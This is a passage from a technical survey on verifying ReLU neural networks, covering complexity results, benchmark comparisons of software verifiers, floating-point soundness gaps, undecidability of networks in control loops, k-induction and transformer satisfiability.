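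Verification becomes PSPACE-hard only when bit-vector properties are combined with a separate bit width. In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump from NP to PSPACE to the richer properties alone, but their own table shows that both are needed. With linear properties, the problem remains NP-complete even with a separate bit width. If the network is already quantized, with weights stored as 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, verification is NP-complete with either kind of property.

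### Bit-vector formulas from ordinary code

A bounded model checker for C also produces bit-vector formulas. Gergely Kovásznai, Andreas Fröhlich and Armin Biere determined how hard it is to solve them and found the same pattern. If the bit width is fixed at 32 or 64, as in most C code, the checker can translate the formula into a somewhat longer Boolean satisfiability problem, and solving it is NP-complete.

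If the formula instead gives the width as a binary number, the difficulty depends on the operations it contains:

| Operations, with the width written in binary | Complexity |
|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT and equality | NP-complete |
| The same, plus shifts by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, plus shifts by any constant | NEXPTIME-complete |

With only the operations in the first row, no bit affects its neighbors. One differing position is enough to show that two values differ, so a satisfiable formula has a solution that is easy to describe even if the width is very large. Alsmann and colleagues express properties using only these operations, and they rely on the first result in the table.

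Shifts by one place connect neighboring bits. Addition can produce such a shift because x + x is x shifted by one place, so a network that outputs x and 2x provides one. Bit-level properties combined with a network's additions therefore reach the second row, although each alone stays in NP. The third row involves shifts over long distances, like those that align floating-point numbers. This suggests, but does not prove, that the open floating-point case may also be harder than PSPACE.

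Checking loop-free code has the same complexity as checking a network when both use the same bit width and comparable operations. Code can be harder to check when it uses operations that a network lacks.

### What worst-case results predict about trained networks

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it does not determine how long a verifier will take on any particular network. The hard networks in these proofs have weights chosen to represent a formula, and nothing in the proofs suggests that training produces similar weights.

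An NP-hard problem can still be solvable in many practical cases. Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers often settle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables that come from real hardware and software. Katz and colleagues make the same comparison with SAT when they describe their solver's performance as reasonable in practice.

One possible explanation for good performance is that hard instances are fragile. The 3-SAT translation above requires outputs that are exactly 0, so a tiny change to a weight could break it. If all hard networks were like this, trained networks might usually be easy to verify, because their weights are never set so precisely. The simplex method is a precedent. It takes exponential time on some specially constructed linear programs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding a little random noise to any linear program makes the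 expected time polynomial.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that adding small random noise to a ReLU network's parameters does not, in general, guarantee fast exact verification. In the proof, the original weights and constants lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. If a verifier were always correct and ran in expected polynomial time for every network after this noise, randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most researchers doubt.

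The construction avoids exact equalities. It uses four ReLUs for each clause with literals a, b and c:

    2/3 · [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)]
      − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

If one literal is 1 and the others are 0, this gives 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. Two true literals give 2/3 − 1/3 and three give 1 − 2/3, both also 1/3. A false clause gives 0. Values between 0 and 1 don't help, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. The network's highest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

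Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. For m clauses, the highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. Soltanalian sets the limit halfway between these values, leaving a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The noise affects more weights as m grows, but its expected total effect on the output is at most about 0.009m. The probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

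A network can therefore be hard to verify without finely tuned weights. But the theorem applies to the worst possible network with noise added, so Soltanalian warns against using it to predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms when few ReLUs are unstable, when the number of inputs is fixed, or when training leaves a wide margin between the network's outputs and the forbidden ones.

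## What happened when program verifiers were run on networks?

Software verifiers can check trained networks as ordinary C programs, but so far this has worked reliably only for very small networks. In the largest test, eight verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs on average, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Network verifiers answer far more queries, but most of them model arithmetic on real numbers, while software verifiers model the rounded arithmetic of the code. The right answer can differ between the two, and researchers have found inputs that violate properties a network verifier had reported as true.

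### Eight verifiers and 912 programs

The test used NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark that Manino and colleagues built from networks and their parts. To detect wrong answers, they needed the right answer for each program in advance. For mathematical functions and networks with a single input, they tried every possible 32-bit value. They built other programs, such as the SAT networks, to have a known answer. For 331 programs translated from VNN-COMP, they relied on network verifiers' results. The property holds for 450 of the 912 programs and fails for 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

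Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program and used the settings its developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024.

| Verifier | Correct, property holds | Correct, property fails | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
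| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but another 121, about a quarter of its total, were wrong. All 121 were false alarms, in which it reported a counterexample to a property that holds. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they tested the unmodified competition version.

CBMC was much better at refuting properties than at proving them. It recognized 305 of the 462 false properties but only 66 of the 450 true ones. Some difference is expected, since one input is enough to refute a property. But Manino and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so some of the 305 successes may have come from invalid counterexamples to properties that happened to be false for another reason.

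### From single layers to whole networks

The larger the program, the fewer right answers the verifiers gave. The percentages in the table are averages over all eight.

| Programs | Number | Correct | Wrong | Correct by CBMC | Correct by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 | 25 |
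| Networks with a limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
| SAT networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a list of signs | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 | 0 |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The single layers have only 2 to 10 inputs. All the complete networks except the Hopfield networks use ReLU, so 631 programs are about complete ReLU networks. On these, CBMC gave 221 right answers and 24 wrong ones, ESBMC gave 38 right answers, and Pinaka gave 15. The other five verifiers gave no right answers.

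ESBMC reaches its limit early on the SAT networks. It solved all 12 networks made from formulas with five variables, four of the 12 with eight variables, and none of those with 13 or more. A five-variable network has 15 to 40 ReLUs, and its formula has only 32 possible assignments, few enough to check by hand. But the program's inputs are floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, and the verifier has to deduce that only 0 and 1 can lead to a counterexample.

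ESBMC used more memory as the SAT networks grew, but very little once they had more than about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues think memory use depends on what the tool was doing when time ran out. Building the formula usually takes less memory than solving it, so ESBMC may have run out of time on the larger networks before it started solving.

As the networks grew, attempts at proof failed before searches for counterexamples did. Among the networks with a limited slope, ESBMC solved ten programs about the smallest ones, which have four neurons per layer. It solved only six about wider networks, all by finding a counterexample.

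### Wrong answers and better tools

Many of CBMC's false alarms came from the C mathematics library, `math.h`, which provides functions such as exp and tanh. For most of these functions, CBMC allows the result to be any number, or any number in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. It can then report a counterexample in which a function returns a value that the real function would not.

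Manino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding C code for the functions from MUSL, an open-source library. CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, while its right answers fell only from 371 to 354. Pinaka's wrong answers fell from 82 to 5. Other tools got worse. CPAchecker, which had made no errors before, now gave 17 wrong answers. ESBMC already uses MUSL's code for some functions, and adding the rest gave it more code to analyze. Its right answers fell from 162 to 147, and it made three errors.

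A ReLU network doesn't need these functions, so the library can't have caused every false alarm. CBMC was wrong about 24 SAT networks, which contain only ReLUs. When Manino and colleagues ran the counterexamples reported for programs without these functions, the outputs did not violate the properties.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested six leading verifiers on 607 properties from the first version of the benchmark. All six gave many wrong answers relative to the number of right ones. SV-COMP adopted the benchmark for its 2024 edition. The developers could study the programs before the competition, and most of the wrong answers disappeared.

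Manino and colleagues later ran old versions of ESBMC on NeuroCodeBench 2.0:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC gave the most right answers, but mostly because of a bug in its k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. The bug made the tool report far too many properties as true. The 2023 version reported that 555 properties hold, and 210 of those answers were wrong, so a count of right answers is poor evidence of ability without a count of wrong ones. The developers discovered the bug only after the first benchmark came out.

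NeuroCodeBench 2.0 became part of SV-COMP in 2026. Some verifiers improved, but much less than they had in 2024. The 2026 version of ESBMC made no errors, but it gave fewer correct answers than the two versions before it. It timed out on the other 798 programs.

### Software verifiers against network verifiers

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022), which came before NeuroCodeBench, used ESBMC to compare original networks with versions that stored their weights in fewer bits. ESBMC had to prove that both versions of a network chose the same class for every input near a given sample.

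For five of the aircraft collision avoidance networks, with 300 ReLUs each, the whole procedure took a few minutes. It also worked for an image classifier with two layers of ten neurons when only ten of the 784 pixels could change, but it timed out when all 784 could. The number of inputs that could change therefore mattered more here than the number of ReLUs.

A longer version of this work, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues), appeared in 2023 and compared software verifiers with network verifiers. According to Manino and colleagues, the software verifiers timed out more often.

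A more recent comparison used 331 programs from VNN-COMP. Manino and colleagues knew the correct answers because network verifiers had already answered these queries. Of the eight software verifiers, only CBMC answered any correctly, and it got 80 right. The networks are small, with 64 to 512 neurons.

Even with the same queries, the comparison isn't like for like:

- The software verifiers had to prove something different, because they checked 32-bit C code. The expected answers for the 125 properties listed as true come from verifiers that reason about real numbers, so some may be wrong for the code.
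- The software verifiers ran on four processor cores, while the leading network verifiers use graphics processors.
- SV-COMP tools have to handle tens of thousands of C programs of many kinds, including device drivers. A network verifier can specialize in layers and activation functions.

### Three possible causes of the gap

Floating-point arithmetic is an obvious possible cause of the difficulty. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so a verifier that translates the multiplication of two such numbers into bits must combine up to 576 pairs of digits before rounding the result. Known weights simplify some of this work, but a network may contain thousands of multiplications. Over the real numbers, by contrast, multiplying by a known weight is a single linear step.

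Rounding can also change the answer. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give this example:

    x = 15             gives  0.9375
    x = 15.00000286…   gives  0.93749994…

Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. For the second input, the computer therefore rounds x + 1 up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result too small. A verifier that ignored rounding would miss this counterexample.

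Missing support for parts of C is a second cause. CPAchecker stopped with an error on 318 programs, partly because it didn't support `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory. 2LS returned "unknown" for 894 programs, often because they used a mathematical function it didn't support. Across all eight tools, almost a third of the unanswered runs ended within seconds. These failures have little to do with how hard the networks are to verify.

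The third possible cause is that software verifiers lack the linear relaxations that network verifiers use to avoid case splits. Their absence seems to matter even without floating-point numbers, since the general SMT solvers that Katz and colleagues tested used exact arithmetic and still failed on most queries.

Böing and colleagues tried another way to reduce the number of cases in 2022: they discarded infeasible paths after every layer. Having made their network with 19 ReLUs manageable this way, they turned to one with 38 ReLUs and compared the method with two SMT solvers that received the whole problem at once:

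| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| MathSAT, whole network at once | 43 minutes |
| Z3, whole network at once | More than five days |
| Listing the feasible paths | 15 hours |
| Checking one property on those paths | 5 minutes 25 seconds |

The list of feasible paths can be reused for other properties of the same network. If every property took as long as the one tested, the method that builds this list would take less total time than MathSAT from the 24th property onward. The choice of solver made an even larger difference, since MathSAT was more than 160 times as fast as Z3 on the same problem.

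Each of these experiments changes more than one factor, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. Linear relaxations can be combined with floating-point arithmetic, since some network verifiers already add rounding errors to their bounds. Manino and colleagues plan to bring linear relaxations and branch and bound to software verifiers.

The results are therefore not evidence against the equivalence between ReLU networks and loop-free programs. The translation worked, and general-purpose program verifiers solved some of the resulting programs. The equivalence guarantees only that program verifiers and network verifiers could, in principle, solve the same problem, not that a general-purpose verifier will be fast or free of bugs.

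### When the proof and the running code disagree

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a proof about real numbers can fail for the code that actually runs. They trained two small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a network verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. For a given image, MIPVerify had to determine whether any small change to the pixels could change the predicted class. Jia and Rinard then searched for counterexamples to its positive answers in three steps:

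1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports that no allowed change affects the class.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to choosing another class.
3. Make random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels until rounding errors tip the result.

They tried this with 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running code misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. The most vulnerable implementation, which failed in 32 of 64 cases, used Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors. Another implementation on the same graphics processor failed in only 8.

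These figures don't measure how often ordinary proofs fail, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, a verifier that uses only bounds, was more conservative. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset, but for none of the darkened ones.

CROWN also failed on a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves. One ReLU in the network should never switch on, and CROWN proved that it never would. But rounding errors switched it on in all five implementations and changed the predicted class.

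Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that detect how a computer performs its arithmetic. A sum as simple as this can reveal the number format:

    (2^24 + 1) − 2^24

Subtracting 2^24 from 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to store 2^24 + 1. A network can use this difference as a switch, so that it classifies correctly on one system and swaps the classes on another. The order of additions can also act as the switch. Szász and colleagues fooled every verifier they tested with networks of this kind.

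More precise arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't solve this problem. For example, *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes proofs that a separate program can check using exact fractions. This would catch the verifier's rounding errors, but the proof would still be about the real-valued network.

Allowing a safety margin, such as by verifying a slightly larger set of inputs, is not enough either. Jia and Rinard point out that a network can amplify rounding errors, so no fixed margin is safe for every network. A verifier can instead follow the same operations as the code and widen its bounds after each one to allow for rounding. This works if the code always performs its operations in a known order. On parallel hardware, the order may change between runs, and a proof would have to cover every possible order.

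Because a C file fixes that order, a software verifier can give a guarantee about code on a microcontroller. Elsewhere, machine-learning software may also merge layers to save time or choose between convolution methods while the network is running, as Cordeiro and colleagues note.

Jia and Rinard also suggest designing the network so that rounding errors can't accumulate. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact result is a multiple of a known step. As long as the computer's error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Every implementation within that error limit then gives the same output, and the verifier can analyze exactly the numbers the code produces.

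## What happens when the network is placed inside a loop?

Verification becomes undecidable, because a ReLU network can carry out any computation if each output becomes its next input, even though a single pass is still a loop-free program. A checker can still search any fixed number of rounds for errors, and an invariant can sometimes prove that no error occurs in any round.

Such loops are common because networks often control machines. A collision avoidance network gives new advice at regular intervals, and each piece of advice changes the situation in which it gives the next one. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, describe such a system with two functions. The network N is the controller, and P is the plant, which is control theory's word for the machine and its surroundings. In round k, they compute:

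    u_k = N(x_(k−1))         the network chooses an action
    x_k = P(x_(k−1), u_k)    the plant moves to its next state

The reachability problem is to determine whether some allowed starting state leads to a forbidden state after some number of rounds. Linear inequalities describe both sets of states, as in an ordinary verification query, and the only difference is that the number of rounds is unlimited.

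### A machine with two counters

Schilling and Zimmermann prove this problem undecidable by building networks that imitate Minsky's two-counter machines. Such a machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c0 and c1, which hold non-negative integers of any size. There are four kinds of instruction:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0.
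- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0.
- STOP ends the run.

The machine continues with the next line unless it jumps or stops. The program counter pc holds the number of the current line, so pc, c0 and c1 describe the machine's whole state. All three start at 0. Minsky proved that no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it ever reaches STOP.

Here is a machine with three lines:

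    0: INC(0)
    1: JZ(1, 0)
    2: STOP

It never stops. Line 0 adds 1 to c0, and line 1 jumps back to line 0 because c1 is always 0.

### One step of the machine as a ReLU network

The network receives pc, c0 and c1 and has to return their values one step later. It first needs to know which line to carry out. For each line l, it computes:

    a_l = ReLU(ReLU(pc − l + 1) − 2 · ReLU(pc − l))

This is 1 if pc equals l and 0 if pc is any other integer. For l = 4, the values are:

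| pc | Calculation | a_4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ReLU(0 − 0) | 0 |
| 4 | ReLU(1 − 0) | 1 |
| 5 | ReLU(2 − 2) | 0 |
| 6 | ReLU(3 − 4) | 0 |

The test would give 0.5 at pc = 3.5, but pc never takes that value. The starting values and all the weights are integers, so every later value is an integer.

If line l is INC(0), its part of the network computes:

    c0' = c0 + a_l
    c1' = c1
    pc' = pc + a_l

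On line l, this adds 1 to both c0 and pc. On any other line, a_l is 0 and nothing changes. For DEC(0), the first equation becomes c0' = ReLU(c0 − a_l).

The jump JZ(0, m) needs one more test, z = ReLU(a_l − c0), which is 1 only if the machine is on line l and c0 is 0. The new program counter is pc + a_l + (m − l − 1) · z. On line l this gives m if c0 is 0, and l + 1 otherwise.

The network contains one such part for every line except STOP, and all the parts work side by side. At most one of them changes the state, while the others return it as it was. With n parts, the network therefore adds up their outputs and subtracts the old state n − 1 times. For the three-line machine, the result is:

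    c0' = c0 + a_0
    c1' = c1
    pc' = pc + a_0 + a_1 − 2 · ReLU(a_1 − c1)

From pc = 0 and c0 = 0, the first round gives pc = 1 and c0 = 1. The second returns pc to 0, the third gives pc = 1 and c0 = 2, and so on. If a machine does reach STOP, all the tests a_l are 0 from then on, so the network returns the same state forever.

The plant in this proof passes the network's output back as the next state, so each round of the loop carries out one step of the machine. If the forbidden states are those in which pc is the number of the STOP line, the loop reaches one exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm for the reachability problem would therefore solve the halting problem for two-counter machines.

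### How small the network can be

The problem remains undecidable for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, even with a single starting state.

The layers get wider as the machine gets more lines, but one fixed network is enough for undecidability if the starting state can vary. Some two-counter machines are universal, meaning they can run any program encoded in their starting counters. Translating one of these machines gives a fixed network for which no algorithm can determine, for every starting state, whether the loop reaches a forbidden state.

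Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the six hidden layers to one by placing them side by side in a single wide layer. Each round passes the results of one old layer to the next, so seven rounds equal one pass through the old network's six hidden layers and output layer. Because an intermediate result could happen to match a forbidden state, they add seven values through which a single 1 cycles, and a state counts as forbidden only when the 1 is back where it started. The new network needs more inputs and outputs because every intermediate result has to be carried over to the next round.

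These proofs all assume exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, c0 would stop growing at 2^24, and checking the loop would be decidable because the program would have finitely many states.

### Recurrent networks and iterated maps

Researchers knew that networks in loops can compute anything a computer can long before they tried to verify neural controllers. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. As Schilling and Zimmermann recount, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved undecidability for such networks in 1991, using a ReLU whose output stops rising at 1. In 1996, Heikki Hyötyniemi simulated two-counter machines with ordinary ReLUs. Schilling and Zimmermann say their own version has mainly pedagogical value.

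Siegelmann and Sontag's construction keeps every number between 0 and 1. It stores a Turing machine's tape as two stacks of bits, one for each side of the machine's reading head. Each stack becomes a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. For example, a stack with 1 on top of 0 becomes x = 0.31 in base 4, which is 13/16. With s(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), the network can read and change the stack:

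    read the top bit:    b = s(4x − 2)         here s(5/4) = 1
    remove the top bit:  x' = 4x − 2b − 1      here 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, or 0.1 in base 4
    add a bit b on top:  x' = (x + 2b + 1) / 4

The digit 2 never occurs, so there is a gap between the stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top. The function s rises from 0 to 1 inside this gap, so the rise causes no errors. The stacks need arbitrarily many digits but not the arbitrarily large numbers that the counters need, so limiting a network's values to a small range does not make the problem decidable.

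Mathematicians found the same behavior in single functions applied repeatedly. Cristopher Moore proved in 1990 that questions about repeatedly applying piecewise linear functions of two variables can be undecidable. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed in 1994 that such functions can simulate any Turing machine, and that functions of one variable must be more complicated to do so. The gaps in the encoding allow the two-variable function to be continuous, so by the theorem of Arora and colleagues, a ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs can compute it. Questions about running even such a small network in a loop can therefore be undecidable.

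A recurrent network usually also reads a new input at each step. Bollig proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether some input string of any length brings the final output to at least 1/2. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about pairs of bit strings. A solution is a sequence of pairs, of any length and with repeats allowed, in which joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. For example, the pairs (1, 10) and (01, 1), in that order, are a solution because both results are 101.

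Bollig's network reads a sequence of pairs of strings, joining the first strings into one string and the second strings into another. It stores each joined string as a fraction x, which becomes (x + b)/2 for each new bit b. With a small change to this coding, the two fractions are equal only if the two joined strings are equal, and the output reaches the limit only in that case.

This proof also needs unlimited precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. The problem is therefore decidable, but 100 values of 16 bits give 2^1600 states, far too many to search exhaustively.

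### Checking a fixed number of rounds

A checker can unroll a control loop like any other loop. If the plant is also loop-free, chaining k copies of the network and the plant produces one loop-free program. The program grows quickly, since 20 copies of a network with 300 ReLUs contain 6,000 ReLUs.

Trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find any reachable error, provided the checker can decide each query. The checker can just run the system if there is a single starting state, but it has to handle all the starting states at once if there are infinitely many. Schilling and Zimmermann use automata that read the digits of real numbers, like those in Bollig's proof for linear real arithmetic. They prove that reachability is semi-decidable if such automata can describe the plant, the starting states and the forbidden states.

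Plants that switch between a finite number of linear maps meet this condition, as long as linear inequalities always determine which map comes next. Schilling and Zimmermann mention that such maps can describe adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The same search also works for plants that multiply real variables, because each fixed number of rounds is still decidable by Tarski's result.

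If no error is reachable, the search never ends. For the three-line machine, the checker would find no error in a million rounds and would still have no proof that none exists. Every such loop has a completeness threshold, a number of rounds after which finding no error proves that there is none. If the machine stops after 500 steps, 500 rounds are enough, and if it never stops, 0 rounds are enough. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of rounds for every loop. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running each machine for that many steps.

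### k-induction and invariants

To cover any number of rounds, a proof has to show that safety carries over from one round to the next. Suppose a vehicle's sensor reports its speed one round late. Let v be the current speed and m the sensor's reading. The network chooses the next speed from the reading:

    v' = ReLU(m − 0.1)
    m' = v

Both values start between 0 and 1, and the property is that v never exceeds 1.

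Ordinary induction would check that v ≤ 1 at the start, and that v ≤ 1 in one round implies v ≤ 1 in the next. The second check fails when v = 0.5 and m = 5, because the next speed is 4.9. No run reaches this state, but the check covers every state with v ≤ 1.

k-induction makes a stronger assumption, namely that the property has held for k rounds in a row. With k = 2, the proof succeeds:

1. The first two speeds are at most 1. The starting speed is at most 1 by assumption, and the next is at most 0.9.
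2. If two speeds in a row are at most 1, so is the third. The sensor reading in the second round is the speed from the first, so it is at most 1, which makes the third speed at most 0.9.

Neither check contains a loop, so a network verifier can carry out both, but the second check needs more copies of the network as k grows.

The invariant "v ≤ 1 and m ≤ 1" supplies the missing fact directly. It holds at the start, and every round preserves it, because the new speed is at most 0.9 and the new reading is the old speed. Checking the invariant takes only one copy of the network, but someone has to find it first.

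The three-line machine also has an invariant, namely that pc lies between 0 and 1 and c1 is 0. When this holds, a_0 equals 1 − pc and a_1 equals pc, so the new program counter is 1 − pc, which again lies between 0 and 1. This proves that the program counter never reaches 2, the line with STOP, which no amount of unrolling could prove.

Because reachability is undecidable, some safe loops have no invariant that linear arithmetic can express. If every safe loop had one, an algorithm could decide reachability by running two searches in parallel, one checking every possible invariant and the other unrolling the loop to look for an error, since one of them would always succeed. By the same argument, there are safe loops for which k-induction fails however large k is.

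Researchers have nevertheless used both methods on trained controllers. In 2021, Tomer Eliyahu, Yafim Kazak, Guy Katz and Michael Schapira presented whiRL, which combines network verification with model checking. They applied it to networks that control internet traffic, choose the quality of streamed video and schedule computing jobs. The same year, Guy Amir, Schapira and Katz added k-induction and a partly automatic search for invariants. These additions let them prove properties that earlier methods could not.

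### Aircraft advice without a time limit

Many tools for control loops analyze the system only for a limited time. Teuber and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees typically cover seconds, while a cruise control system must be safe however long the trip lasts. Their method uses an invariant from control theory.

An expert first proves, without considering any network, that a certain set of actions keeps the system safe forever. In the cruise control example, the car may always brake as hard as it can, and may choose another acceleration only if a formula shows it is safe. The proof provides an invariant and a condition for permitted actions. A verification query then checks whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state that satisfies the invariant. If there is no such state, the system is safe for any number of rounds. The differential equations for the car's motion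 appear only in the expert's proof, so the query contains a single copy of the network and no loop.

Teuber and colleagues applied this method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, and which network is in use depends on the previous advice. They checked eight networks for the case in which the other aircraft flies level:

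| Previous advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes |
| Climb or descend at a minimum rate (six networks) | All six unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

An exhaustive search found between 5,259 and 49,428 input regions containing counterexamples for each unsafe network. In one case, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advice was to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

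A counterexample to such a query does not necessarily prove that an accident can happen. The state may never occur, even though it satisfies the invariant, or the action may be harmless, even though the expert's condition excludes it. The two positive results are also narrow. They do not cover the "clear of conflict" message, and a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

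Teuber and colleagues trained another network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average in tests, but their analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Transformers and generated text

A language model also runs in a loop. Its network, a transformer, reads all the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), chooses the next one, adds it to the text and starts again. A single pass over a text of fixed length has no such loop. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a transformer that reads a text once and accepts or rejects it accepts any text at all. If the text has a maximum length, an algorithm can try every possible text. Without a maximum, the answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic:

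| Use of the transformer | Length of text | Precision | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Limited | Any, if the output is computable | Yes |
| Single pass | Unlimited | Exact | No |
| Single pass | Unlimited | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | No |
| Single pass | Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Token by token | Unlimited | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | No |

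The two negative results for a single pass hold for networks that have access to each token's position and attend only to the tokens with the highest score. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simpler model in which each position attends to just one other. For this model, the problem is decidable but can require exponential memory.

The last row follows from a proof in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) that closely resembles the one for controllers. Each new token records one step of a counter machine. A counter's value is the number of tokens that increase it minus the number that decrease it, and the transformer can compare such counts by attending to the earlier text. The row's assumption of logarithmic precision comes from *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which attributes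 it to this proof. Models in use have a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so the undecidability results don't apply to them.

Model checkers for programs with loops can help prove properties that hold for texts of any length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses one to verify programs in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can recognize correctly nested brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. The researchers translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for control software, and pass them to Kind 2, a model checker that uses k-induction and searches for invariants. Kind 2 can prove, for instance, that two programs accept the same texts. The general problem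 is undecidable, but learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total on each test case. These proofs are about C-RASP programs, and the researchers have no method for translating a trained transformer into one.

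## Is the contrast only a choice of what to analyse?

The contrast is largely a choice of what to analyse, at least for decidability and worst-case complexity. Checking a ReLU network and checking a loop-free program with the same arithmetic are both NP-complete, and putting either one inside an unbounded loop makes the problem undecidable. Networks and programs may still differ in how hard they are to check in practice.

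### The case that it is

The usual contrast compares networks that run once with programs that may run forever. If we give both the same kind of loop and the same arithmetic, the difference disappears:

| Setting | ReLU network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, exact linear arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single pass, fixed number of bits | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Unbounded loop, exact linear arithmetic | Undecidable | Undecidable |
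| Unbounded loop, fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The argument has three premises:

- **Both sides use the same arithmetic.** Removing loops is not enough, since checking a loop-free program that multiplies unbounded integers is undecidable.
- **Both sides have the same kind of property.** Here, the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear.
- **The length of a program means its length after unrolling.** A network's description lists every layer, but a few lines of code can describe an enormous number of steps.

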